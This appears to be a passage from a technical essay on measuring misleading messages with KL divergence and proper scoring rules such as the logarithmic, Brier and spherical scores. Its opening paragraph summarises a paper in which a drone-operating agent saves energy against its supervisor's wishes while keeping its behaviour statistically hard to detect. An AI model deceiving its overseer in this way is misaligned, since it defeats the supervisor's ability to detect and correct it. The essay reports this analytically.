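*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) uses KL for a different purpose, which is to measure how easily a supervisor could detect an agent's deception. The agent operates a surveillance drone. Its supervisor wants the drone to fly fast, but the agent would rather save energy without being caught. It therefore looks for a way of flying that keeps both energy use and D(actual behaviour‖expected behaviour) low. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, the smaller this divergence is, the more often any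 test of the drone's flight must go wrong. The inequality holds in either order, so it doesn't show which one is right. One advantage of the chosen order is that the divergence, like the energy use, is then an average over what the agent actually does. Here too the truth comes first and the observer's expectation second, but the deceiver wants the divergence to be small.

The forum post *a criteron for deception* applies forward KL to deception. In its first definition, Alice deceives Bob if she makes a statement that she expects to increase the KL divergence from her beliefs to his. In its second, she deceives him if she expects the statement to make him more surprised to learn the truth. The two are equivalent if, as far as Alice knows, what Bob comes to believe doesn't depend on which state is true. The post uses this order of the divergence without justifying it, but the equivalence depends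 on it, because the divergence weights states by Alice's probabilities only when her beliefs come first.

When the listener knows more than the speaker, the two definitions can disagree about whether a message is deceptive. The post's example is a patient who describes strange heart problems to a cardiologist and expects the cardiologist to become confident of a diagnosis the patient can't predict. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the patient and the cardiologist both start at 0.5 on each, and the patient expects the cardiologist to reach 0.95 on whichever is right. The patient then expects the forward KL between their beliefs to rise from 0 to 0.83, which the first definition counts as deception. But the patient also expects the cardiologist's logarithmic score to improve from 0.69 to 0.05, so the description is honest by the second definition.

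Reversing the direction doesn't help, because reverse KL also rises, from 0 to 0.49. The problem comes from comparing the cardiologist's new credences, which depend on facts the patient doesn't know, with the patient's old ones. The state-by-state average that defines misleadingness for an unsure speaker avoids this problem, as long as each term uses the credences the listener would have in that state.

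## Unbounded penalties when the truth gets almost no credence

As the credence in the true state falls towards 0, the logarithmic penalty rises without limit, while the Brier and spherical penalties level off. The scores therefore differ most over people who already thought the truth unlikely. Suppose one message lowers a receiver's credence in the true answer to a yes-or-no question from 0.01 to 0.0001, and another lowers a different receiver's from 0.9 to 0.5. Both messages are misleading under every strictly proper score, but the first is more misleading under the logarithmic score, and the second is more misleading under the Brier and spherical scores.

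| Credence in the truth | Rise in logarithmic score | Rise in squared distance | Rise in spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Squared distance here is (1 − q)², half the Brier score, where q is the credence in the truth. A message's effect on the logarithmic score depends on the ratio between the credences in the truth before and after it. The first message divided that credence by 100, while the second divided it by only 1.8. On the other two scores, the first receiver was already near the maximum penalty, so the message could add little to it.

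### Two speakers and a hundred listeners

The same disagreement affects averages. Suppose a hundred people each have credence 0.8 in a true report that their tap water is safe. Speaker X gives vague hints that lower everyone's credence to 0.6. Speaker Y tells a wild story that 95 people ignore, but the other five believe it and their credence falls to 0.001.

The mean squared distance rises by 0.12 for X and 0.048 for Y, so X misled the group more by that measure. Y misled the group more by the mean logarithmic score, which rises by 0.288 for X and 0.334 for Y.

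A credence of 0 in the truth gives an infinite logarithmic score, so people who compute these scores often set a floor, the smallest credence they allow into the formula. With a floor of 0.01, Y's five believers are scored as if their credence in the truth were 0.01. The mean rise for Y is then 0.219, and X is again the more misleading speaker. Y is more misleading only if the floor is below about 0.0025.

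Floors vary widely in practice. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a floor of 0.001 for training language models to forecast events. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) clips credences at 10⁻⁶ when scoring language-model agents that estimate their own chance of finishing a task. Neither floor would change the comparison between X and Y. But if Y's five believers had dropped to exactly 0, the mean rise would be 0.68 with the floor at 10⁻⁶, 0.334 at 0.001 and 0.219 at 0.01. So someone who publishes only the average can decide which speaker looks worse by choosing the floor.

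### Why the penalty might need to be steep

One reason for a steep penalty is that someone who is nearly certain of a falsehood needs a lot of evidence to correct her belief. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if a particular answer is true as if it is false, and that answer is in fact true. Two independent results like this raise a receiver's credence in the answer from 0.01 to just over 0.5. A receiver who starts at 0.0001 needs four of them to get that far, so her evidence has to be about 100 times as strong. If she starts at exactly 0 and updates by Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise her credence.

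This supports a steep penalty near 0, but it isn't quite an argument for the logarithmic score. Undoing the drop from 0.9 to 0.5 takes evidence that favours the truth by a factor of 9, or 2.20 nats, while the logarithmic score changes by only 0.59. A score that measured the evidence people would need, using the logarithm of their odds, wouldn't be proper, because a speaker with any credence above 0.5 would expect a receiver to do best by being certain.

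Another reason is that some decisions, like the homeowner's choice of fire insurance, depend on very small probabilities. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) imagines an event that happens one time in ten. One forecaster always gives it probability 0, and another always gives it 1/4. The first gets a lower (better) Brier score on average, but Jewson calls the forecast of 0 "a disaster", since it rules out an event that does happen. A forecast of 0 also scores better on average than one of 1/400 when the event's probability is 1/1000.

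A speaker with credence 0.1 in a flood might move a listener's credence from 0.25 to 0. This brings her closer to his view by squared distance, with her regret falling from 0.0225 to 0.01, but her forward KL rises from 0.07 to infinity. Which verdict is better depends on the precautions she might be offered. If a flood would cost her $1,000, protection against it is worth $100 by the speaker's credence. At 0 she would refuse that protection even for $20, whereas at 0.25 she would have paid $240 for it. Squared distance fits a listener who is equally likely to be offered precautions at any price, and Jewson's intuition fits one who is mostly offered cheap ones. He restricts his argument to users who can't say in advance what they will have to decide, but even they may know that some precautions, such as smoke alarms, are cheap.

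Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, study earthquake forecasting, where probabilities are always small. They use a true probability of 0.001, comparable to the estimate for a large earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one struck the city. With that probability, someone who thinks such an earthquake impossible gets a better Brier score on average than anyone with a credence above 0.002. Serafini and colleagues say that the penalty should fit the task, and that the logarithmic score may suit systems that broadcast an alarm when the probability crosses a threshold, because overconfidence there may lead to deaths.

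The hardest case to defend is the infinite penalty for a credence of 0. The economist Reinhard Selten, who gave axioms for the Brier score, complained that this penalty makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call a very improbable event impossible. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* accepts the description but considers the penalty fair. Someone with credence 0 in a truth would, in theory, take any number of bets against it and lose them all. Leaving even a little room for doubt keeps the penalty moderate. It is about 28 nats when an event given one chance in a trillion happens.

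### Stakes, measurement and outliers

McCutcheon's bettor can lose an unlimited amount only if her bets are unlimited. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) offers a more realistic bettor, noting that the logarithmic score can be read as the utility of someone who values wealth logarithmically. Suppose she has $100, divides it between the two answers in proportion to her credences, and doubles whatever she put on the right one. Lowering her credence in the truth from 0.9 to 0.5 leaves her with $100 instead of $180. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 leaves her with 2 cents instead of $2. The logarithmic score counts the second loss as bigger, though it is $1.98 and the first is $80. That is correct only if ratios of wealth are what matter, even when she has only pennies left. They may be what matters to someone who has staked everything she owns, but most beliefs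 put only a limited amount at risk.

Very small credences are also hard to measure. A survey that accepts only whole percentages records every credence below 0.005 as 0. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of people who explained their forecasts in writing, found that estimates of exactly 0 and 1 were not uncommon. It used the Brier score and noted that logarithmic scoring would have required adjusting those estimates. Selten made the related point that there is usually no good theoretical reason to give an event a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻¹⁰.

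McCutcheon has two answers to Selten. First, the probability of an outcome that combines many separate events can be tiny and still easy to estimate. A knockout tournament with 64 players has 2⁶³ possible sets of results, and the most likely set might have a probability of about one in a billion, but a forecaster can estimate that probability by multiplying ordinary probabilities for each match. Second, for a rare oddity, such as a coin landing on its edge, an error in the probability hardly matters on average. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵, a receiver who assigns it 10⁻¹⁰ has a forward KL of 0.0001, and one who assigns it 10⁻⁵⁰ has a forward KL of 0.001.

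That second answer works when the benchmark is a well-informed speaker's credences, because forward KL multiplies the large penalty by the small chance of incurring it. It doesn't help a judge who knows that the coin landed on its edge. The two receivers then receive penalties of 23 and 115 nats, though the difference would affect almost nothing either of them would do.

A single receiver can also dominate an average. In the tap-water example, one listener's credence could fall from 0.8 to about one in four trillion, which is too small for any survey to measure. That change alone would raise the mean logarithmic score as much as X did by moving all one hundred people to 0.6.

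The problem occurs in real data. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, scored 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from three days in April 2016. The forecasts' mean squared distance was 0.0676, but their mean logarithmic score was infinite because several of them put the chance of rain at zero and it rained. Painsky and Wornell then adjusted the forecasts with a simple formula they had fitted to January data. The mean logarithmic score fell from infinity to 0.234, while the mean squared distance barely changed, at 0.0675.

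A judge can also make the opposite error and miss an infinite regret because the record is too short. If an earthquake has a daily probability of 0.001, someone who always gives it credence 0 has a perfect logarithmic score until one strikes, and there is about a 90% chance that none will in the first hundred days.

### What a low logarithmic regret guarantees

Whatever its faults, the steep penalty makes a low logarithmic regret informative. It limits how much a receiver can lose in any decision, whatever the decision is. The argument starts from Pinsker's inequality, which holds for any number of states:

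D(p‖q) ≥ ½(Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|)².

Therefore, if the forward KL is 0.02 nats, the gaps between the benchmark's credences and the receiver's add up to at most √0.04 = 0.2.

Now suppose that action a is best by the benchmark p and that the receiver, with credences q, chooses action b. Write dᵢ for the payoff of a minus the payoff of b in state i, and R for the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. Her expected loss under p is Σ pᵢdᵢ. Because she chose b, she expects it to do at least as well as a, so Σ qᵢdᵢ is zero or negative. Subtracting that sum from her loss can't make it smaller, which gives

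loss ≤ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)dᵢ ≤ R Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| ≤ R√(2D(p‖q)).

With a forward KL of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2 of the payoff range, and some decisions come very close to this limit. Suppose the benchmark probability of yes is 0.6 and the receiver's credence in yes is just under 0.5, so that the forward KL is 0.0201. She can choose a ticket that pays $10 if the answer is yes or one that pays $10 if it is no. She takes the second. By the benchmark, it is worth $4 and the first is worth $6, so she loses $2 out of a range of $10.

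The limit is weak for larger regrets. At 0.5 nats it equals the whole payoff range, so it guarantees nothing about the car buyer, whom the seller left at 0.58 nats. The limit falls to 0.02 of the range only when the forward KL falls to 0.0002 nats.

With two states, Brier regret gives the same guarantee, because Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| is then exactly the square root of twice the Brier regret. But the Brier guarantee gets weaker as the number of states grows. Suppose there are 200 states, the benchmark spreads its credence evenly over half of them, and the receiver spreads hers evenly over the other half. If she bet on which half contains the truth, she would be certain to lose, according to the benchmark's credences. Yet her Brier regret is only 0.02. Her logarithmic regret is infinite, which seems to describe her position better.

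The converse fails, because a receiver can have a huge logarithmic regret and still lose very little in any decision. If the benchmark gives an event a credence of 0.01 and the receiver gives it 10⁻⁵⁰, the forward KL is about 1.1 nats, nearly twice the car buyer's. But the absolute gaps add up to only 0.02, so her expected loss is at most 0.02 of the payoff range. If she gives the event a credence of 0, the forward KL is infinite, but the limit on her expected loss is still 0.02. *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (2015) states the general result that two distributions can have an arbitrarily small total absolute gap and an arbitrarily high KL divergence. *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) shows that the divergence has an upper limit if the ratios pᵢ/qᵢ are bounded. A receiver who gives every state a credence of at least 0.01 meets this condition, and her forward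 KL is at most 100 times her Brier regret.

### Painsky and Wornell's bound

A low logarithmic regret also guarantees a low regret on many other scores. For example, Brier regret is never greater than forward KL in nats. The gaps pᵢ − qᵢ add up to 0, so the sum of their squares, which is the Brier regret, is at most half the square of Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|. By Pinsker's inequality, this bound is at most the forward KL.

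Painsky and Wornell prove a more general result for yes-or-no questions. If D is the regret of another score and G is its convex function, then

D(p, q) ≤ C × (forward KL from p to q)

for every p and q, where C can be any number greater than half of G″(0.5). The other score has to meet these conditions:

- It is strictly proper, and a perfect forecast scores 0.
- The penalty for a wrong credence, multiplied by that credence's distance from the extreme where the penalty is greatest, shrinks to 0 at that extreme.
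- The penalty is a convex function of the credence, both when the answer is yes and when it is no.
- The penalty has three continuous derivatives.

The result depends mostly on convexity, which stops the score's weight on decision thresholds near 0 and 1 from growing faster than a fixed multiple of the logarithmic score's weight.

The Brier score meets all the conditions. The theorem allows any C above 2 for it, though Pinsker's inequality shows that C = 1 is enough. The spherical score doesn't meet the conditions, because its penalty isn't convex when the credence in the truth is close to 0. Spherical regret is still at most 0.71 times forward KL, because the spherical weight never exceeds 2.83 and the logarithmic weight is never below 4.

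Some strictly proper scores have no such bound. The boosting loss, a score from machine learning, has a penalty of 2√((1 − q)/q) for credence q in the truth. This penalty isn't convex when q is near 1. With a benchmark of 0.01 and a receiver at 10⁻⁸, the regret on the boosting loss is about 200, while the regret on the logarithmic score, which is the forward KL, is only 0.13.

For more than two states, Painsky and Wornell prove similar bounds for scores whose regret is a sum of one term per state and is convex in the receiver's credences. They also prove a similar bound for any score whose convex function is nowhere more sharply curved than some fixed multiple of the logarithmic score's.

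These results limit how large a regret can be after a message, so a judge who wants to rule out serious harm on any of these scores can check the logarithmic regret alone. That check won't show which messages misled, because a message can lower the regret on one score and raise it on another. The nurse's remark about Harry, for instance, improved the detective's logarithmic score but worsened her Brier score.

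### Floors, mixtures and bounded scores

A floor on the credence in the true state removes the infinite penalty, but the resulting score isn't proper. Suppose the floor is 0.01 and a speaker has credence 0.02 that a medicine has a dangerous side effect. He expects a penalty of 0.098 for a listener who shares his credence, and 0.092 for one who is certain that the medicine is safe. The second listener's penalty is slightly lower if the medicine is safe, and the floor limits her penalty if it isn't. By this measure, he should tell her that there is no risk, and the same holds for any credence below about 2.7 times the floor. Ye and colleagues also give a counterexample for their floor of 0.001, and they use the Brier score in their main experiments.

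For a yes-or-no question, a judge can instead count credences below 0.01 as 0.01 and credences above 0.99 as 0.99. This score is proper, because certainty no longer scores better than a credence of 0.99. It isn't strictly proper, because a speaker with credence 0.005 expects a listener with credence 0 to score the same as one who shares the speaker's credence. With more states, the clipped credences no longer sum to 1, and dividing them by their total makes the score improper again. The floor also has to shrink as the number of states grows. In McCutcheon's tournament, a floor of 0.01 would give every sensible forecaster the same score.

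Mixing avoids the sudden cut-off. The judge mixes the receiver's credences with a uniform distribution, say with weights of 98% and 2%, and takes the logarithmic score of the result. With two states, no credence in the mixture can be below 0.01. But this score isn't proper either, because a receiver can improve her expected score by exaggerating her credences to offset the mixing. A speaker with credence 0.9 in a state expects the receiver to score best with a credence of about 0.908, and a speaker with credence 0.99 expects her to score best with a credence of 1.

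The rule is strictly proper again if the judge mixes the truth in the same way. With two states, the judge scores the mixed credences as though the true answer had a probability of 0.99 and the false one 0.01. The speaker's expected score is then lowest when the receiver's mixture equals his own, which happens only when their credences are equal. The score can rise by at most about 4.5 nats. This is the right correction if 1% of recorded outcomes are wrong.

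The last option is to use a bounded score, such as the Brier or spherical score, from the start. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a theoretical paper on forecasting, covers only scores that are bounded or change at a limited rate, and it excludes the logarithmic score because its loss can be infinite.

Raghu and colleagues use a family of scores that runs between the Brier and logarithmic ones for yes-or-no questions. Each member of this beta family weights a decision threshold c by c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). For any positive α and β, the score is strictly proper and its worst penalty is finite. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score, apart from a constant multiple, and letting both approach 0 gives the logarithmic score. When both are ½, the drop from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the score by 0.18 and the drop from 0.9 to 0.5 raises it by 0.26, so near-zero credences count for much more than on the Brier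 score but don't outweigh everything else. Unequal values penalize one kind of error more than the other. With α = 2 and β = 4, which Raghu and colleagues also try, the worst penalty for doubting a truth is twice the worst penalty for believing a falsehood.

The table applies each remedy to the two speakers and gives the mean rise in the score.

| Score | Strictly proper? | Speaker X | Speaker Y |
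|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.288 | 0.334 |
| Logarithmic, with a floor of 0.01 on the true state | No | 0.288 | 0.219 |
| Logarithmic, clipped to between 0.01 and 0.99 | Proper, but not strictly | 0.288 | 0.219 |
| Logarithmic, with 2% mixing of credences | No | 0.283 | 0.214 |
| Logarithmic, with 2% mixing of credences and truth | Yes | 0.274 | 0.211 |
| Beta family, α = β = ½ | Yes | 0.131 | 0.072 |
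| Squared distance | Yes | 0.120 | 0.048 |
| Spherical | Yes | 0.138 | 0.048 |

At these settings, X is the more misleading speaker under every remedy. But with a small enough floor, a small enough share of mixing, or values of α and β close enough to 0, Y would be the more misleading speaker, as under the logarithmic score. Strict propriety doesn't determine how small these values should be, because the mixed score and the beta family are strictly proper at all of these settings.

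## Arguments that one measure is the right one

Infinitely many scores are strictly proper, so anyone who thinks only one of them measures inaccuracy has to defend a further requirement. Douven notes in *Scoring in Context* that most theorists have backed either the logarithmic or the Brier score, and that they disagree partly because they have reasoned from different examples. Supporters of the logarithmic score usually require the score to depend only on the credence in the true state, while supporters of the Brier score usually require the distance between two belief states to be the same in both directions.

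### Locality and the logarithmic score

A score is local if it depends only on the credence in the true state. With three or more states, the logarithmic score and its constant multiples are the only local strictly proper scores. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966 for differentiable scores, and McCutcheon showed that it also holds without differentiability.

The proof is short if the score is differentiable. Let f(x) be the score of a receiver whose credence in the true state is x. Suppose a speaker and receiver share the credences p. If she shifts a tiny amount of credence from state 2 to state 1, his expectation of her score changes at the rate p₁f′(p₁) − p₂f′(p₂). By strict propriety, he expects her score to be highest when her credences match his, so this rate must be 0, and p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂). With at least three states, p₁ and p₂ can be any two positive numbers that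 sum to less than 1. For any two credences x and y, we can choose a third, z, small enough that x + z and y + z are both less than 1. Then x·f′(x) = z·f′(z) = y·f′(y), so x·f′(x) is the same for every x, and f(x) must be a multiple of ln x plus a constant.

The argument fails when there are only two states, because p₂ is always 1 − p₁. The credence in the true state then fixes the other credence, so every scoring rule satisfies locality.

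One of McCutcheon's several arguments for locality starts from a guessing game with 1,024 numbers, where finding the right one takes ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities. A player who starts with equal credences is −log₂(1/1024) = 10 bits away from the truth, and her inaccuracy is the amount she still has to learn. This describes the logarithmic score well, but it assumes that the logarithm is the right measure of learning.

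Another argument links accuracy to evidence. Suppose two forecasts are rival hypotheses about the chances of three outcomes, and the first outcome occurs. By Bayes' rule, that outcome supports whichever forecast gave it the higher probability, whatever they gave the others. If the better-supported forecast must also count as the more accurate one, the score has to be local. The economist Reinhard Selten, who favoured the Brier score, rejected the logarithmic score even though he accepted that it has this close connection to likelihood.

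McCutcheon finds his third argument harder to answer. Someone tosses a coin, and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy's credences are 0.7 in heads, 0.1 in tails followed by a six, and 0.2 in tails followed by another number. Beatrice's are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads. Beatrice gets the better Brier score (0.135 to Amy's 0.140, where lower is better), and the spherical score also favours her. But they agreed about the coin and disagreed only about how the die would land, and nobody rolled it. Under both scores, a remark about the die that changed Amy's credences to Beatrice's would count as informative, and one that changed Beatrice's to Amy's would count as misleading.

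A defender of the Brier score can point to the doctor whose patient had flu. At first, she gave nearly all the credence she didn't give to flu to a kidney infection. McCutcheon's argument implies that this belief went untested, because it was about what the patient had if he didn't have flu. But the belief could still have done harm, since a doctor with credence 0.49 in a kidney infection might prescribe antibiotics for it. By contrast, nothing depends on the die once the coin has landed heads. Locality is therefore most plausible when it doesn't matter to the receiver which falsehood she believes.

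A practical advantage of the logarithmic score is that it can be added up across questions. Suppose a listener has credence 1/2 in rain in New York and 1/2 in rain in Tokyo, and treats the two as independent. A message changes these credences to 1/3 and 4/5, and it rains in both cities. With McCutcheon's figures, the scores are:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance for each city, added up | 0.500 | 0.484 |
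| Brier score over the four combinations | 0.750 | 0.844 |
| Logarithmic score, by either method | 1.386 | 1.322 |

The message is informative if we score the cities separately with squared distance, but misleading if we apply the Brier score to the combinations. With the logarithmic score, the two methods agree because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. They agree even if the questions aren't independent, as long as each credence is conditional on the answers to the earlier questions. A judge who uses the logarithmic score can therefore score a long conversation one question at a time. This is convenient, but a judge who uses the Brier score can also get definite verdicts by fixing the partition beforehand.

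### Updating on uncertain evidence

Another argument for the logarithmic score concerns evidence that changes a credence without making anything certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that when experience changes someone's credence in a proposition, she should keep the ratios between her credences in the states where it is true, and do the same for the states where it is false.

Suppose a mechanic has credence 0.6 that a car's battery is at fault, 0.2 that it's the starter motor and 0.2 that it's the fuel pump. A faint noise lowers her credence in an electrical fault, meaning the battery or the starter, from 0.8 to 0.5. Jeffrey's rule gives her new credences of 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. She could instead choose, from all the credences that put 0.5 on an electrical fault, the ones she expects, by her old credences, to be least inaccurate. With the logarithmic score, this gives the same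 answer as Jeffrey's rule. With the Brier score, it takes 0.15 from each electrical fault, which leaves 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5.

The Brier answer is odd because her credence in the starter falls by three quarters and her credence in the battery by only one quarter, though the noise was no evidence about which of the two was more likely. If the noise had lowered her credence in an electrical fault to 0.3, the Brier method would have reduced her credence in the starter to zero.

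Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew pointed out the conflict in 2010, and McCutcheon reads them as preferring to give up Jeffrey's rule rather than the Brier score. In a 2012 reply, Levinstein showed that the logarithmic score agrees with Jeffrey's rule, but he did not endorse it as the only measure. Besides rejecting Jeffrey's rule, an opponent can deny that the mechanic should use her old credences to choose her new ones, since the noise has given her a reason to change them. In that case the example doesn't count against the Brier score.

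### Symmetry and the Brier score

In 1998 Selten derived the Brier score from four axioms, which Douven summarizes. The first three require that the order of the states not matter, that adding a state with no credence not change the score, and that the score be strictly proper. The fourth, which Selten called Neutrality, requires that regret stay the same if the benchmark and the receiver's credences swap places. The logarithmic and spherical scores also satisfy the first three axioms, so Neutrality is the axiom that singles out the Brier score.

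For a smooth convex function G, one can see why from the formula for regret. Take two receivers with credences q and r. The difference between their regrets is linear in the benchmark p. If swapping the arguments changes nothing, then

D(q, p) − D(r, p) = G(q) − G(r) − ∇G(p)·(q − r)

must be linear in p as well. That requires the slopes of G to be linear in p, so G must be quadratic. A quadratic G that treats all states alike is a multiple of the squared length of the credence vector, up to terms that don't affect regret, and the resulting regret is a multiple of the Brier regret.

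Selten defends Neutrality, the requirement that when one of two theories is right, the other should be equally far from the truth whichever theory is wrong. He considers this only fair when we don't know which one is right. But suppose one listener ends up 0.99 confident when the speaker's credence is 0.5, and another ends up at 0.5 when the speaker's credence is 0.99. Both have a Brier regret of 0.48, while forward KL is 1.61 for the first and 0.64 for the second. Anyone who thinks it worse to make people nearly certain about an open question than to leave them undecided about a near certainty should reject Neutrality.

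McCutcheon objects that the equality Selten wants fails once people have beliefs about anything else. Let A and B be independent events with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2. One person has credence 1/2 in A, and another has credence 1/4 in B, so both have a Brier regret of 0.125. If each also has the correct credence in the other event and is scored over the four combinations of outcomes, their Brier regrets become 0.063 and 0.078, so adding a correct belief has made them unequal. Their logarithmic regrets stay at 0.131 and 0.144.

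Selten also objected that the logarithmic score is too sensitive to small probabilities. He calls a score hypersensitive if two belief states can be arbitrarily close together and still have an arbitrarily large regret. Even if he is right, this doesn't favor the Brier score over the spherical score, because both are bounded.

In 2010, Leitgeb and Pettigrew argued for the Brier score by requiring inaccuracy to be an increasing function of the straight-line distance between credences and truth values, then adding conditions that leave only the Brier score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they gave no reason for using this distance. With the sum of the absolute differences instead, the same conditions lead to the absolute-distance measure, so their choice of distance excludes that measure "essentially by fiat".

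Joyce argues by analogy with archery targets, which are circular because a miss in one direction is normally as bad as an equal miss in any other. If archers were scored by the sum of the vertical and horizontal gaps, an arrow 9 inches low and 2 inches right would beat one 6 inches low and 6 inches right, although the second is closer to the bull's-eye. The analogy is weaker for credences, whose possible values form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Moving to the edge of the triangle rules out a state, and no direction on an archery target has a comparable meaning.

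Marcello D'Agostino and Corrado Sinigaglia also derived the Brier score in 2010, by requiring inaccuracy to be a sum of terms that depend on the differences between credences and truth values. An objection in the encyclopedia is that one could use ratios instead of differences throughout, and their conditions would then permit a logarithmic score. The dispute about elimination messages also depended on the choice between differences and ratios.

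*Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (Pettigrew 2018) summarizes a book in which Pettigrew argues for the Brier score from symmetry. He starts with scores that are strictly proper, continuous and additive, meaning that they add up over propositions. He then requires the divergence behind the score to be symmetric, which leaves only the Brier score. He adds this requirement because he thinks his argument for the probability axioms fails if several scores are legitimate. Someone who doubts that there is only one legitimate score can understand why he wants one and still reject symmetry. In later work with J. Robert G. Williams, he used a test based on calibration instead. If two of three propositions are true, for example, the most accurate way to give all three the same credence must be to give each 2/3. Among additive, continuous scores, this test allows every strictly proper one.

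### The case for the spherical score

Supporters of the spherical score have mostly pointed to its advantages. Levinstein recommends it for decisions that depend on whether something is more likely than not. Unlike the Brier score, it satisfies the principle that ruling out a falsehood can't mislead, and unlike the logarithmic score, it is bounded. But other strictly proper scores could share these advantages.

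Joyce describes a feature that counts against the spherical score. On a yes-or-no question, the score is concave when the credence in the truth is below about 0.36, so a small move towards the truth lowers the score by more than an equal move away raises it. Suppose everyone in an audience has credence 0.1 in a true claim, and random rumours push half of them up to 0.15 and half down to 0.05. Their average spherical score improves from 0.890 to 0.887, but their average squared distance worsens from 0.810 to 0.813 and their average logarithmic score worsens from 2.30 to 2.45.

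Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, people with credence 0.1 would still expect such rumours to make them less accurate. But a judge who knows the truth would have to say that the rumour-monger informs the audience on average. Joyce argues that random changes of belief should never count as an improvement in this way, though he treats this requirement as optional.

### Accepting more than one score

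Joyce thinks the arguments only narrow the choice to a broad class of scores. His case for strict propriety has two premises. The first is that any credences that obey the probability axioms could be the right ones to have, for instance for someone who knows that they match the objective chances. The second is that a score is defective if someone with the right credences would expect different ones to score at least as well. Alan Hájek objects to the first premise because propositions about the chances may not themselves have chances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the objection might extend to propositions about mathematics or ethics. Even if both premises are true, they don't favour any one strictly proper score over another.

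Pettigrew asks what it means to say that several scores are legitimate. He considers three answers: that one score is correct but nobody can know which, that accuracy is vague and only the comparisons on which all legitimate scores agree are definite, or that each person may choose a score. He finds none satisfactory. His example is Phil, whose credences are 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation. On the logarithmic score summed over the two propositions, some other pair of credences is more accurate than Phil's whether the claim is true or false. The same holds on the summed spherical score, but no single pair beats Phil's on both scores. Joyce replies that Phil's beliefs are still defective, because on every reasonable score some alternative is certain to be more accurate.

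The same three answers apply to misleading messages. If there is one correct score but nobody can identify it, nobody can know whether the nurse misled the detective by ruling out Harry. If a verdict is definite only when all legitimate scores agree, the nurse neither misled nor informed her. This second answer works acceptably if the only legitimate scores are the three standard ones, since they often agree. If every strictly proper score is legitimate, hardly any message about three or more states gets a definite verdict. Under the third answer, an accused speaker can choose the score that clears him, unless the judge has fixed one beforehand.

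On Levinstein's pragmatic account, the right score reflects the decisions the receiver may face. Any proper score could therefore be right for someone, and the same person may need different scores for different propositions. For a message with many readers, averaging over all their decisions gives another proper score.

Levinstein's account is limited by its assumptions that credences don't affect the events they are about and have no value in themselves. The first is false if a rumour that a bank is failing causes a run on the bank. The second is false for someone who enjoys believing that her colleagues are fond of her. If they aren't, a lie that maintains her belief may never affect her decisions, and on this account it then does her no harm. Many people would still say that the liar wronged her.

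Douven also thinks the right score depends on the purpose, but his reason concerns closeness to the truth. In his example, three teachers predict whether a student will get an A, a B or a C, and the student gets a C.

| Teacher | Credences in A, B, C | Brier | Logarithmic | Douven's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.117 |
| Emma | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.189 |
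| Frank | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.117 |

David and Emma get the same Brier and logarithmic scores, although David put most of his misplaced credence on the grade next to the right one. Douven's score rates David better because it weights squared errors more heavily the further a grade is from the true one. A remark that changed Emma's credences into David's would improve her score on Douven's measure but leave all three standard scores unchanged.

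But Douven proves that no score of this form is proper. Given his current credences, David should expect a better score from credences of about (0.146, 0.548, 0.306). If he adopted those, he should then expect a better score from another set. After 442 such steps, he would settle at about (0.083, 0.833, 0.083). Douven argues that how much this matters depends on what the score is for.

A measure for grades can have both properties. One such measure scores the propositions "the student got an A" and "the student got at least a B" by squared distance and adds the results. It is strictly proper, and gives David 0.37, Frank 0.45 and Emma 0.61. It is an instance of Dunn's remedy, which was to score separate propositions and weight them by their importance.

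In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica (2019) ask which measures of the information in a piece of news equal its value in some decision problem. That value is how much the receiver gains, judged by her new credences, from acting on them instead of her old ones. A measure qualifies if it is never negative, is 0 when the news leaves her credences unchanged, and gives two pieces of news the same expected total whichever comes first.

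The absolute gap between old and new credences fails the last condition. Suppose a credence starts at 0.5, one piece of news would settle the question, and another would move the credence to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. If the decisive news comes first, the expected sum of the gaps is 0.5. If it comes second, the expected sum is 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. The expected sum of squared gaps is 0.25 in either order.

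The regrets of proper scores meet Frankel and Kamenica's conditions when the new credences are the benchmark. McCutcheon's guessing game therefore describes only one of many defensible measures of how much someone has left to learn. Like Skyrms's measure of the amount of information in a signal, Frankel and Kamenica's measures can't be used on their own to identify a misleading message.

### The worst case over all scores

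Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, avoid choosing a score. They look for forecasting methods that, over a series of events, do almost as well as the best constant forecast on every bounded proper score at once. Such forecasts are useful when the forecaster doesn't know what decisions people will base on them.

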